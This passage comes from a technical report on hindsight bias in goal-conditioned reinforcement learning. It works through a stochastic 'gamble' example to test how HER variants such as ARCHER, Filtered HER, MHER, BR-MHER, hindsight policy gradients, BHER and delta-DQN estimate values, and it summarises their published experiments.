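ARCHER changes the reward for a success but not the number of failures labelled g, so successes still outnumber failures by 5 to 3 among the samples with that label. If training gradually returned both weights to 1, as Lanka and Wu suggest, the estimate for the gamble would go back to 0.625.

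The factor can differ between actions if the agent pursues several goals, and ARCHER can then introduce an error even in a deterministic environment. Suppose one route reaches g in one step and another in two, and γ is 0.9. HER learns their correct values, 1 and 0.9. Suppose also that the agent takes the short route only when it aims for g, and the long route almost only when it aims for other goals. A fifth of the short route's successes then keep their original goal, while nearly all of the long route's successes labelled g are relabelled. With λr = 0.5 and λh = 2, the short route gets a value of 1.7 and the long route about 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent prefers the slower route.

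### The same gamble with negative rewards

ARCHER can change the agent's choice if the reward is −1 for every step that misses the goal. The trap must then hold the agent forever, because if it ended the episode, a fall would incur only one step's penalty and would be better than completing the detour. With γ = 0.9, staying in the trap forever has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The gamble's value is then 0.75 × −10 = −7.5, compared with −4.10 for the detour's five penalised steps. HER counts only 0.375 of the gambles labelled g as failures, so it values the gamble at −3.75 and the agent gambles here too.

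ARCHER's weights for negative rewards could be λr = 1 and λh = 0.5. The estimate for the gamble stays at −3.75, because every fall labelled g has its original goal and so keeps its full penalty. Some of the detour's steps have g as a hindsight goal and receive only half the penalty. Under the "future" strategy, the average penalty drops from 0.8 on the first step to 0.67 on the fifth. This raises the estimate for the detour from −4.10 to −3.07, so the agent now takes the detour.

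This is the right choice, but the estimated probability of success is still 0.625 instead of 0.25. ARCHER also overestimates the detour, which happens to offset its overestimate of the gamble. If the gamble works half the time, its true value is −5 and the detour is still the better choice, but ARCHER estimates −1.67 for the gamble and −3.07 for the detour, so the agent gambles.

### Weights on rewards and weights on the loss

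Schramm and colleagues describe ARCHER as weighting the loss, the squared difference between the estimate and the target, more heavily for hindsight goals than for original ones. But Lanka and Wu's equations and algorithm apply the weights to the rewards and leave the loss unweighted.

A weight on the reward changes the value that a sample pulls the estimate towards, while a weight on the loss changes how strongly the sample pulls. With loss weights of 0.5 for original goals and 1 for hindsight goals, and with the 0/+1 reward again, the estimate for the gamble becomes

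(50 × 0.5 + 200 × 1) / (50 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.5 + 200 × 1) = 225/300 = 0.75

The detour keeps its value of 0.59, since all its samples give the same value. The error is therefore larger than under HER with four hindsight goals per original goal, and the same as with eight. Reversing the loss weights lowers the estimate to 0.5, as using only two hindsight goals would. This is still twice the true value but low enough for the agent to take the detour.

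## Bias-reduced replay: filtering transitions and multi-step targets

Two papers published after ARCHER have "bias-reduced" in their titles. Manela and Biess delete relabelled samples in which the action had no influence on the result. Yang and colleagues add up rewards over several steps to speed up learning, and limit the error this introduces. Both methods improved on HER in simulated manipulation tasks, but neither lowers the 0.625 estimate for the gamble. A 2023 extension of the multi-step method raises the estimate to 0.83.

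### Deleting goals the agent had already achieved

Manela and Biess criticise ARCHER for changing the rewards of all relabelled samples, whether misleading or not. Their own method, Filtered HER, deletes only the misleading ones, such as the missed penalty kick that HER counts as a success. Before storing a transition from s to s′ with a hindsight goal g′, it checks whether the agent had already achieved that goal before acting:

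delete the sample if φ(s) = g′, otherwise store it

Samples with original goals bypass this check.

Suppose the ball lies at x until a kick on the third step moves it to y. If HER relabels the first step with x, the filter deletes the sample because the ball was already there. If HER relabels that step with y, the filter keeps the sample, which shows a run-up that led to a successful shot. If the player never touches the ball, every hindsight goal is x, so the filter leaves only the samples with original goals.

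Manela and Biess justify the deletion with importance weights. The ideal weight of a sample is its frequency in real episodes divided by its frequency in the buffer. A real episode ends when the agent achieves its goal, so it never contains an action taken after that point. Such samples therefore have an ideal weight of 0, which amounts to deleting them. Manela and Biess leave every other weight at 1 because they do not know the true frequencies and expect the distortion to be minor in most cases.

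The distortion is large in the gamble example. The correct weights are the inverses of the bias ratios, 0.4 for successes and 2 for falls, but the filter leaves both at 1.

The justification for the filter also depends on the episode ending at the goal. In some tasks the agent must keep an object in place after getting it there, so episodes normally include actions taken at the goal. In these tasks, the filter would delete hindsight samples from which the agent could learn to leave the object alone.

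### Lucky samples pass the filter

Before the gamble, the agent is in s, which is neither g nor the trap, so all 800 relabelled samples pass the filter. The samples labelled g still consist of 250 successes and 150 failures, and the gamble's estimated value stays at 0.625. Each step of the detour leads to a new place, so the detour's value stays at 0.59 and the agent still gambles. Unlike the missed kick, the gamble changes where the agent ends up, but chance determines whether that is g or the trap.

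The filter does not help even when every failure leaves the object where it started. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts to throw a ball to g, each ending the episode, and the ball doesn't move in 750 of them. HER relabels 600 of these failures with the ball's starting position, and the filter deletes all 600. None of them had the label g, so the estimate for g is still 250/400 = 0.625. Half of the remaining samples have hindsight goals, but the error is larger than h = 0.5 would give (an estimate of 0.40), because HER removed four fifths of the failures from the label g before the filter ran.

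The filter's decision depends on s and g′ but not on s′. For any state and goal, it deletes either all hindsight samples or none, so it cannot change the proportion of lucky outcomes among those that remain. An agent that stores a separate value for each combination of state, action and goal therefore has the same fixed point as under HER for every goal it has not yet achieved. This is true in deterministic and stochastic environments. The filter can still help a neural network, which generalises between goals.

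*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng et al., 2025) uses a broader filter that keeps trajectories in which the agent interacted with the object. This can also exclude trajectories in which the object moved on its own, as a falling air-hockey puck does. But a lucky throw involves an interaction, so it would pass this filter too.

### Prioritising instructive goals

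Manela and Biess also change how HER selects hindsight goals from those reached later in an episode. They call a hindsight goal instructive if it resembles the goals the agent will have to achieve and the buffer does not yet contain enough goals like it.

The method first scores a hindsight goal g′ by its closeness to the original goals:

μ(g′) = ∫ exp( −‖g′ − x‖² / 2σ² ) D(x) dx

D(x) is the density of original goals at position x, and σ sets how far learning about one goal should carry over to its neighbours. A goal in the middle of the target region scores high, one near the edge scores lower, and one far outside scores close to zero. Manela and Biess begin with σ² = 2 and gradually reduce it to 0.2.

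Dividing the scores by their total gives q*, the desired share of each goal in the buffer. The method compares this with the actual share q, using a grid of cells, and gives each goal a priority proportional to

max(q* − q, 0)

Suppose the desired shares of three cells are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the actual shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first cell has too many samples, while the other two are each short by 0.1, so the method picks the second and third cells about equally often. Manela and Biess replace the first cell's weight of zero with 0.002, which gives it about a 1 per cent chance of being picked.

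This scheme fails if objects start inside the target region, because their starting positions then get the highest scores. Manela and Biess therefore did not use the Fetch tasks.

Prioritisation has no effect on the gamble example, where each episode offers only one hindsight goal. In longer episodes it can increase hindsight bias. The earlier example with two risky steps, from s to m and from m to g, shows how. Each step has a 0.5 chance of success. If prioritisation always relabels the first step of a successful episode with g, instead of choosing m half the time, that step appears to succeed with probability 0.75 instead of 0.67. The estimated chance of completing both steps rises from 0.56 to 0.625, further from the true 0.25.

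### Results on ball-throwing tasks

Manela and Biess built three two-dimensional tasks in which the agent must pick up a ball and throw it at a target outside its reach. In "Hand", the agent controls the position of a hand. "Hand-Wall" adds a wall that the ball must clear. In "Robot", the agent controls the joint speeds of an arm. The ball starts in the hand or gripper half the time and otherwise within reach. The reward is 0 at the target and −1 elsewhere. Manela and Biess do not describe any randomness in the effects of actions, so the tasks do not test hindsight bias.

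They trained DDPG agents with HER alone, with the filter added, with prioritised goals added, and with both, and ran each version 15 times. Plain HER had a success rate close to zero and barely got the ball closer to the target. The filter raised the success rate in all three tasks, and adding prioritisation raised it further and made the runs more consistent. The filter helped less in Robot, where the arm finds the ball more easily. Prioritisation mattered most in Hand-Wall, where the throw is harder.

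Manela and Biess also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the distribution of hindsight goals in the buffer was from the desired distribution q*. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Task | HER | With prioritisation | With filter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 2.03 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Hand-Wall | 5.06 | 4.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
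| Robot | 2.32 | 1.99 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Most of the improvement came from the filter, which removed many samples of a ball lying on the floor. The table shows that the method worked as intended, but it does not report errors in the Q-values.

The Q-values at the start of the episode are more direct evidence for the claim that useless samples make a network too optimistic. Agents without the filter usually had higher estimates than agents with it, although they performed worse. The exception was Hand, where the agent with both changes succeeded so often that its estimate was the highest.

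### Adding up rewards over several steps

In Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay (MHER), Yang and colleagues relabel n consecutive transitions with the same hindsight goal g′ and use the target

y⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ Q(sₙ, π(sₙ, g′), g′)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the recomputed rewards and sₙ is the state after n steps. If the episode ends earlier, the target stops there.

Suppose all estimates are zero and the agent has completed the six-step detour once. With one-step targets, only the last step has a target above zero in the first round of updates. With n = 3, the last three steps get targets of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the same round.

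Multi-step targets introduce an error caused by policy mismatch. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average error that grows in proportion to n − 1. The limit also grows with the average penalty in the buffer, so they expect larger errors in tasks where the agent is rarely at its goal. In their experiments, plain MHER performed worse at large n, and the decline was greater when a robotic hand had to move its fingertips to target positions than when the Fetch arm had to pick up a box.

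The usual correction multiplies later rewards by importance weights for the recorded actions. This does not work well with a deterministic policy. A recorded action gets a weight of zero unless it exactly matches the policy's choice, which almost never happens with continuous actions, so the corrected target reduces to the one-step target. Yang and colleagues also tried subtracting an estimate of the error, but this worked less well, possibly because the estimate relied on inaccurate Q-values.

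### Averaged and model-based targets

One of their two remedies, MHER(λ), averages the targets for one to n steps:

ŷ = Σ λⁱ y⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σ λⁱ, for i = 1 to n

With λ = 0.7 and n = 3, the weights are about 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. In the earlier case, the recorded path reaches the goal on its third step, although the policy could reach it on the second. The one-step target is the correct 0.9, and the other two are 0.81. The weighted average of the three is 0.85, so the error falls from 0.09 to about 0.05. A smaller λ would reduce the error further but slow the spread of rewards.

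Model-based MHER (MMHER) replaces the later recorded steps with steps simulated by a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. The target starts with a recorded transition, and the current policy then chooses actions for the hindsight goal in the simulated steps. An accurate model would remove the error from outdated actions, but prediction errors accumulate over the simulated steps. MMHER therefore takes a weighted average of this multi-step target and the one-step target, with a weight of α/(1 + α) on the multi-step target, or about 0.29 for the paper's choice of α = 0.4.

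Yang and colleagues compared both methods with DDPG, HER and a version of HER that uses a curriculum to choose hindsight goals. They tested them on eight tasks with the Fetch arm, a Sawyer arm and a robotic hand, using five random seeds per experiment. Both methods learned faster than the baselines and achieved higher average success rates. MHER(λ) was better on most arm tasks, and MMHER was better on the hand tasks, where the multi-step error is larger. In the box-pushing task, the value estimates rose faster than HER's but on average did not deviate from the level where HER's settled. That is the desired result in a deterministic task, but in a stochastic task HER's estimates may themselves be wrong.

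### Multi-step targets and chance

Schramm and colleagues note that MHER addresses HER's off-policy error but not its hindsight bias. The estimate for the one-step gamble therefore remains 0.625.

Completing the two risky steps requires luck in both transitions. Under the "future" strategy, HER keeps the original goal g for 200 of every 1,000 samples of the first step, and the agent completes both steps in 50 of these. Of the 800 relabelled samples, 200 also come from successful episodes, and HER labels half of these g and half m. The 300 samples labelled g therefore include 150 successes, so a two-step target gives an estimated chance of success of 0.50. One-step HER gives 0.56, and MHER(λ) with λ = 0.7 gives 0.53. The multi-step targets lower the fixed point, but their estimates are still at least twice the true value of 0.25.

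Random transitions cause MMHER another problem, because its model predicts a single next state and learns by minimising squared error. If an action leads to g or the trap with equal probability, the prediction with the smallest average error lies halfway between them, where the agent may never land.

A model that sampled the possible next states in their true proportions would avoid this problem. Its training data would also be free of hindsight bias, since the model does not use goals. But the target would still begin with a recorded transition whose goal HER may have chosen in hindsight. In the two-step example, the first step would appear to succeed with probability 0.67 and the simulated second step with the correct probability of 0.5. The estimate would therefore be 0.33, or 0.49 after averaging with the one-step target at α = 0.4.

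### Favouring the higher targets

Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that MHER(λ) and MMHER worked well only for small n. They divide the multi-step error into "shooting bias", which accumulates on the way to the goal, and "shifting bias", which is an error in the value of being at the goal.

Shifting bias arises because Wu and Chen's episodes continue after the agent reaches its goal. The reward is −1 away from the goal and 0 at it, so the goal state should have a value of 0 if the agent can stay there. But multi-step targets may include recorded actions that moved the agent away. If this adds an error of −0.1 per step and γ is 0.9, the total error is −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, and it spreads to the states before the goal. Wu and Chen's method, BR-MHER, therefore stops adding recorded rewards at the first goal state and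 uses a one-step target from there.

BR-MHER's remedy for shooting bias relies on old actions sometimes being better than the current policy's. Suppose a recorded path reaches the goal in two steps and the policy would need three. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, the recorded path gives a target of 0.9, and the policy's own path gives 0.81. Training on the higher target helps the agent learn the better route sooner. BR-MHER favours such targets by giving errors a weight of 0.75 when the target is above the current estimate and 0.25 when it is below. It also averages targets as in MHER(λ).

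In a deterministic environment, targets for the same state, action and goal differ because of what the agent did later, apart from errors in the network. A high target then usually indicates better actions. If chance affects the outcome, a high target may only indicate good luck. In the gamble example, the 250 successes get a weight of 0.75 and the 150 failures a weight of 0.25, so the estimate becomes

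(250 × 0.75) / (250 × 0.75 + 150 × 0.25) = 0.83

This is further from the true 0.25 than HER's 0.625. Even without relabelling, the same weights would raise the estimate to 0.5. BR-MHER therefore changes the fixed point in a stochastic environment, but in the wrong direction for this gamble. Wu and Chen call their technique quantile regression, but the loss squares errors of up to 10, so here the estimate converges to a weighted average rather than an exact quantile.

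Wu and Chen tested only deterministic environments to keep hindsight bias out of their analysis, and they list stochastic ones as future work. They ran BR-MHER on six robot tasks and two empty grids, with up to seven steps per target on the robots and ten on the grids. With the longest targets, it had a higher success rate than HER in four of the eight tasks and matched it in the others. On a 25-by-25 grid, the success rate of MHER(λ) fell from about 85 per cent with five-step targets to 40 per cent with ten-step targets, while BR-MHER stayed at 100 per cent. On the 50-by-50 grid, BR-MHER's results ranged from about 30 to over 95 per cent, depending on the random seed.

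Puck sliding was an exception that shows the risk of favouring high targets. Once the puck is moving, the arm can no longer affect it, so the recorded actions contain no better strategy. Wu and Chen suggest that the asymmetric weights instead favoured positive errors in the network's own estimates, which made the values slightly too optimistic and probably hindered learning. When they removed the asymmetric weights but kept the rule for stopping at the goal, the agent did better than with MHER(λ).

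Their measures of bias use only successful evaluation episodes, so these measures would also need changing for a stochastic test. In the gamble example, every successful episode has a return of 1, so BR-MHER's estimate of 0.83 would look 0.17 too low, although it is 0.58 too high when failures are included.

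## Importance weights on actions: hindsight policy gradients and BHER

Plappert and colleagues suggested importance weighting to correct hindsight bias. Hindsight policy gradients, a method from the same year as HER, apply it to the probabilities of the agent's actions. Bias-corrected HER (BHER), published online in 2021, corrects the likelihood of relabelled data in Q-learning. In the gamble example, hindsight policy gradients in their basic form give the gamble its correct value of 0.25. Correcting for actions alone leaves HER's estimate at 0.625, which is the main point of an objection to BHER.

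### How importance weighting works

Suppose 40 per cent of a town's households live in the centre and 60 per cent in the suburbs. Central households own 0.5 cars on average and suburban ones 1.5, so the average for the town is 1.1. A survey of 100 households reaches 80 in the centre and 20 in the suburbs, which gives an unweighted average of 0.7.

An importance weight is the share a group should have divided by the share it has in the data. Here the weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a central household and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a suburban one. The weighted average is correct:

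(80 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 × 1.5) / 100 = 1.1

In general, if x should occur with probability p(x) but enters the data with probability q(x), its weight is p(x)/q(x). The data must contain every kind of case that matters. If a survey includes no one from the suburbs, for example, reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

Large weights also make the result depend on a few samples. If the survey had reached only one suburban household, that household would have had a weight of 60. A second car there would then have raised the estimate for the whole town by 0.6.

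### Reusing an episode for another goal

Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, apply this idea to policy gradient methods. These methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. The policy π(a | s, g) is now the probability of choosing action a in state s for goal g. After an episode, the basic update is

Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ, g) × (reward received after step t)

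The term ∇log π is the change in the policy's parameters that most quickly raises the recorded action's probability. Actions followed by high rewards therefore become more probable.

Suppose the agent pursued a goal o, and the method reuses the episode for a goal g. The probability of the whole trajectory under the original goal is

p(τ | o) = p(s₁) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ, o) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The probability under g has the same form, with g in place of o. The environment responds to an action in the same way for every goal, so the transition probabilities are the same in both expressions, as is the probability of the start state. They cancel in the ratio:

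p(τ | g) / p(τ | o) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ, g) / π(aₜ | sₜ, o)

The weight is a product of ratios of action probabilities. The agent can compute it from its own policy, without a model of the environment.

Suppose that the agent in the gamble example sometimes aims for the trap. It gambles with probability 0.4 when it aims for g and 0.8 when it aims for the trap. When an episode aimed at the trap is reused under g, a gamble has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a detour has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3.

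| Result | Episodes aimed at the trap | Weight for goal g | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled and reached g | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Gambled and fell | 600 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Took the detour | 200 | 3 | 600 |

The weighted numbers are what 1,000 episodes aimed at g would give on average. Weighting corrects the number of gambles but leaves their success rate at 0.25, because successes and falls get the same weight.

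This works because the method applies every goal to every episode and weights each goal by how often the agent has to pursue it. An episode that missed g still counts as an attempt at g. Rauber and colleagues prove that the average update is the true gradient of the expected reward, even in stochastic environments.

### Variance and computing time

The product of ratios can become very small or very large in long episodes. Ten ratios of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001, and ten ratios of 1.5 to about 58. A few trajectories can then dominate an update.

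Rauber and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each reward only by the ratios for the actions that came before it, since later actions cannot have influenced that reward. If an agent passes b on the second step of a ten-step trip to c, the weight for goal b contains two ratios instead of ten. These ratios need not be small, because a policy that usually travels to c through b may also be likely to take the same first steps when its goal is b.

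Even so, learning was unstable in preliminary experiments, which Rauber and colleagues attribute to the estimator's potentially high variance. They therefore normalised the weights. In the notation that Rauber, Ummadisingu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Sparse-Reward Environments with Hindsight Policy Gradients*, use in the later journal version, the weight of trajectory i is in effect

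wᵢ / Σ wⱼ

The sum runs over all trajectories in the batch, separately for each goal and time step. This estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the true gradient as the batch grows, but it can be biased in a small batch. With a single trajectory, for example, the normalised weight is always 1, so there is no correction.

Evaluating every episode for every goal would take a lot of computing time. But if the reward is zero until the agent reaches a goal, any goal that the episode missed contributes zero to the update, so the method can consider only the "active" goals, for which the episode earned a reward. The computing time still grows with the number of active goals, so some of the experiments used only a sample of them. Rauber and colleagues note that this sampling generally makes the estimator inconsistent.

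### Results with and without hindsight

Rauber and colleagues compared the normalised estimator (HPG) with a goal-conditioned policy gradient without hindsight (GCPG). They also tested versions of both with a value baseline, an estimate of the expected reward that the update subtracts from the actual reward to reduce variance. The reward for reaching the goal was the number of remaining steps plus one, so faster routes gave a higher reward.

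The tasks were bit flipping with 8 and 16 bits, two 11-by-11 grids, the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and a version of the Fetch pushing task with eight discrete actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent had to reach a random position on the screen without being caught by an enemy. The table gives the average reward during training with 16 episodes per update. Each result is the mean of 20 runs for bit flipping and the grids, and of 10 runs for the other two tasks.

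| Task | HPG | GCPG | HPG with value baseline | GCPG with value baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 4.72 | 3.44 | 4.04 | 3.31 |
| 16 bits | 7.39 | 0.00 | 6.09 | 0.00 |
| Empty room | 16.83 | 10.96 | 17.12 | 10.68 |
| Four rooms | 8.75 | 6.12 | 8.08 | 6.61 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6.80 | 6.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Fetch pushing | 13.15 | 4.42 | not tested | not tested |

Hindsight made the largest difference where random success was rare. With 16 bits, neither method without hindsight learned anything. Ms. Pac-Man was the exception, possibly because HPG used only three active goals per episode there. When HPG used more active goals, with two episodes per update, it scored 6.58 to GCPG's 5.29, although results varied widely between runs.

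The value baseline sometimes hurt performance. On both bit-flipping tasks, HPG with a baseline learned excellent policies and then lost them with further training. Rauber and colleagues suspect that the baseline was still inaccurate when the policy was already good. When they removed the action ratios from HPG, its results depended more on the learning rate.

Four rooms is the task with explicit randomness, because a random action replaces the agent's chosen action with probability 0.2. All the policy gradient methods ended with unsatisfactory policies on this task, though those with hindsight learned faster.

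A further experiment compared HPG with HER, which used a deep Q-network (a neural-network version of Q-learning) and the "final" strategy. The two were equally efficient on 8 bits, and HPG was slightly ahead on 16. HPG learned the pushing task, but HER did not learn at all. Rauber and colleagues believe that better settings would have helped HER, since Andrychowicz and colleagues had solved a similar task with it. HER did much better than HPG in Ms. Pac-Man and in four rooms.

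An agent loses little by relying on luck in four rooms, so the result there is less surprising than HER's known bias in stochastic environments might suggest. At worst, a random move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell, and it can correct its course on the next step. A grid with traps would be a better test of hindsight bias.

### Does the method share HER's bias?

Blier and Ollivier write that hindsight policy gradients have a bias similar to HER's, but they give no proof or experiment. The theorem by Rauber and colleagues contradicts this claim for the basic estimator. Variants can behave differently, and this report's own calculations below test several of them on the gamble example.

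They use the weighted episodes from the table above: 100 successful gambles, 300 falls and 600 detours. A successful gamble earns a reward of 1. The detour earns 0.59, which has the same effect as discounting. The term ∇log π includes a division by the action's probability, so the values that drive the update are

gamble: 100 × 1 / (1,000 × 0.4) = 0.25

detour: 600 × 0.59 / (1,000 × 0.6) = 0.59

These are the true values, and the agent learns to take the detour.

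Using only achieved goals does not change this. The 300 falls are left out of the calculation for g, but each would have contributed zero, and the method still counts them when it divides by 1,000. HER instead averages over only the samples labelled g, so every missing failure raises its estimate. The shortcut depends on a reward of zero for missing the goal. With a reward of −1 per step, the falls would contribute penalties, and leaving them out would make the gamble look better.

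Normalising over all episodes does not cause an error here either, because the weights already add up to 1,000. If an implementation normalised only over the episodes that reached g, whose weights add up to 700, both values would rise by the same factor, to 0.36 and 0.84. The estimates would be too high, but the detour would still be the better choice.

The agent would make the wrong choice if the implementation also normalised separately for each arrival time. Successful gambles all arrive on the first step and detours on the sixth, so each group's weights would add up to 1 and the number of failures would no longer matter. The gamble would have a value of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the detour 0.59/0.6 = 0.98. Updates would favour the gamble until the agent chose it 63 per cent of the time. The published formula avoids this error because it includes failed trajectories in the sum for each time step.

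A value baseline causes an error in a version that Rauber and colleagues did use. When the agent gambles with probability 0.4, its expected reward for g is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.59 = 0.454. After subtracting this baseline, a successful gamble counts as 0.546, a detour as 0.136 and a fall as −0.454. But the update leaves out the falls, because g is not an active goal in an episode that ended in the trap. The gamble's value is then 0.25 × 0.546 = 0.136, the same as the detour's. With the falls included, it would be −0.20.

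| Version | Gamble | Detour | Final probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal for every episode | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Achieved goals only | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Normalised over all episodes | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Normalised over episodes that reached g | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0 |
| The same, but separately for each arrival time | 2.50 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Achieved goals only, with a value baseline | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

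With an accurate baseline, the agent therefore settles on gambling 40 per cent of the time instead of never. If it gambles less often, the baseline rises, which lowers the detour's value more than the gamble's, and the updates push the agent back towards 40 per cent. Rauber and colleagues had agents take the most probable action in evaluations, which here would still be the detour. But if the gamble worked with probability 0.4, the same updates would lead the agent to gamble every time, even though the detour would still be worth more.

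Blier and Ollivier are therefore wrong about the basic method but right about this variant. Rauber and colleagues themselves warn that a value baseline restricted to active goals generally makes the estimator inconsistent.

They also suggest combining their policy update with a critic, a network that estimates values, and training the critic with HER. In a stochastic environment, this would bring hindsight bias back. The critic would value the gamble at 0.625, and the weights on actions would not correct that value.

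### Bias-corrected HER

Bai and colleagues show that HER rests on a false assumption that hindsight goals should not change the likelihood of the transitions and trajectories used in training, and that this assumption biases the learning objective. They report that their correction, BHER, outperformed several leading multi-goal methods on robotics tasks. According to *Consistent Experience Replay in High-Dimensional Continuous Control with Decayed Hindsights* (2022), BHER accounts for how likely the agent is to reproduce a sampled trajectory, then reduces the bias with an approximate projection over each batch.

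Schramm and colleagues object that BHER makes a false assumption of its own, namely that the next state is independent of the goal once the state and action are known:

f(s′ | s, a, g) = f(s′ | s, a)

This is correct for the goal the agent pursued, and hindsight policy gradients rely on it to cancel the transition probabilities. It is false for a goal chosen from the outcome, as the bias ratio showed.

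*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already described hindsight sampling as equivalent to changing the environment's dynamics so that they lead to the goal more often. According to the paper, changing only how often states and actions appear is much less serious. This is compared to training a regression on inputs from a different distribution, which often works well in practice and already happens with any replay buffer.

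A full correction for a relabelled sample has one factor for the action and another for the next state. If the next state is assumed to be independent of the goal, the second factor is always 1. In the gamble, all 400 samples labelled g contain the same state and action, and all come from episodes aimed at g. Under this assumption, the 250 successes and the 150 falls therefore get the same weight, and the estimate stays at 0.625.

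If the agent also aims for the trap, weights on actions do change the estimate, but they do not correct it. Take 1,000 episodes aimed at each goal, with the same gambling probabilities as before, 0.4 for g and 0.8 for the trap. With h = 0.8, HER labels g on all 100 successes and 60 of the 300 falls from the episodes aimed at g. It also gives this label to 160 of the 200 successes from the episodes aimed at the trap. The estimated value of the gamble is

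(100 + 160) / (100 + 160 + 60) = 0.81

Weighting the 160 borrowed successes by the ratio of action probabilities, 0.5, gives

(100 + 80) / (100 + 80 + 60) = 0.75

This is lower but still three times the true value. If the agent gambled with probability 0.2 when it aimed for the trap, HER would borrow only 40 successes, and its estimate would be 0.70. The weight would then be 2, and the corrected estimate would again be 0.75. Correcting for actions can therefore increase or reduce the error. It gives the borrowed successes the frequency they would have if the agent had aimed for g, but does not add the missing falls.

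The objection does not apply to deterministic environments, so good results on robotics tasks do not contradict it if those tasks are deterministic. HER has no hindsight bias in deterministic environments, so any benefit of BHER there would have to come from faster learning or a better fit by the network.

Bai and colleagues published the BHER paper online in September 2021, before *USHER* appeared in July 2022, so the paper does not answer the objection.

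### Decayed hindsight rewards

*Consistent Experience Replay in High-Dimensional Continuous Control with Decayed Hindsights* also proposes its own correction. It uses the product of action-probability ratios for the whole trajectory, as hindsight policy gradients do, but applies it to the value of a relabelled sample. For an original goal g and a hindsight goal g′, the factor is

m = Π π(aₜ | sₜ, g′) / π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

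To limit variance, the method caps m at a constant below 1. It then changes the reward so that the target for a relabelled sample becomes m times the usual one:

y = m × [ R(s′, g′) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g′) ]

A relabelled success therefore gets less weight if the current policy is unlikely to repeat the recorded actions when given the new goal. This is roughly the opposite of ARCHER, which increases the reward for relabelled successes.

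The article tests the method on a simulated parking task by comparing estimated values with the average reward over 100 further attempts. Standard HER overestimated the values, but the overestimate gradually disappeared with decayed rewards. The article also reports that the method had the best average performance of the replay methods compared on the simulated Fetch and robotic-hand tasks. The parking experiment does not separate errors due to chance from other causes of overestimation.

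The correction does not stop the agent from gambling in the gamble example. All episodes aim for g, so the ratio of action probabilities is 1 for successes relabelled with g, and the cap reduces it to, say, 0.9. The gamble's estimated value becomes

(50 × 1 + 200 × 0.9) / 400 = 0.575

The factor reduces the detour's estimated value more, because it lowers the target again on each of the detour's six steps. Under the "future" strategy, that value falls from 0.59 to 0.42. The gamble's lead over the detour grows from about 0.03 to 0.16, even though the gamble's own estimate becomes slightly more accurate.

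## Goals sampled independently of the outcome: delta-DQN

HER removes falls from the data labeled g, and correcting for the agent's actions does not restore them. Blier and Ollivier's delta-DQN keeps them by sampling training goals independently of the outcome. It correctly estimates the gamble's value as 0.25 and learns a task with the freeze action on which HER fails. However, it learned nothing on a task where a robot arm had to push a box, which HER learns easily.

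### Random goals and the gamble example

Hindsight bias arises because some next states make the label g more likely than others. Suppose the training procedure instead draws the goal independently of s′, given s and a. Then f(g | s′) equals f(g | s, a), the bias ratio is 1 for every outcome, and

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a)

The goal may still depend on s and a, because this changes only how often training updates each Q-value.

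In the gamble example, the agent can reach seven places: g, the trap and the five intermediate states of the detour. Suppose that 175 of 700 samples of the gamble reached g and 525 ended in the trap, and that each sample is labelled with one of the seven places at random. On average, 100 samples get the label g, of which 25 reached g and 75 ended in the trap. The estimated value is 25/100 = 0.25, which is correct. Of the 100 samples labelled "trap", 75 ended there, so the estimate of 0.75 is also correct.

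UVFA also meets the condition, because the agent has its original goal before it acts. HER nearly meets it when hindsight goals are drawn from all the states encountered in training, since the goal then usually comes from a different episode.

Random goals rarely match the outcome, so most samples earn no reward. Only 100 of the 700 samples earn one, 25 for g and 75 for the trap, whereas every relabelled gamble earns one under HER. With a million equally likely goals, one sample in a million would earn a reward.

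### How the chance of a reward shrinks

With noise in n dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance ε of a goal shrinks like εⁿ, so halving ε divides that chance by 16 in four dimensions and by 64 in six.

Blier and Ollivier's test environment is a torus, a cube with sides of length 1 whose opposite faces join. The agent is at its goal if the distance between them, averaged over the coordinates, is at most 0.05. For a goal drawn uniformly at random, the chance that a given state meets this condition is about 1 in 940 in four dimensions, 1 in 15,000 in six and 1 in 3 billion in fifteen. An episode has 200 steps, so an untrained agent would see about one rewarded state every five episodes in four dimensions and one every 77 in six.

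Removing the noise does not solve this problem. Blier and Ollivier point out that if the agent can reach a goal exactly by choosing the right actions, the true Q-value stays well above zero however small ε is. But an agent that explores with random continuous actions still almost never sees the reward, so it cannot learn that value.

### Shrinking the goal region to a point

Blier and Ollivier's solution is to let ε go to zero and compensate by dividing the reward by the volume of the goal region, λ(ε). Suppose goals lie on a loop of length 1 and the goal region has length 0.1. A random goal then earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.1. If the region has length 0.01, it earns 100 with probability 0.01. The average is 1 in both cases, but the variance rises from 9 to 99 and grows without limit as the region shrinks.

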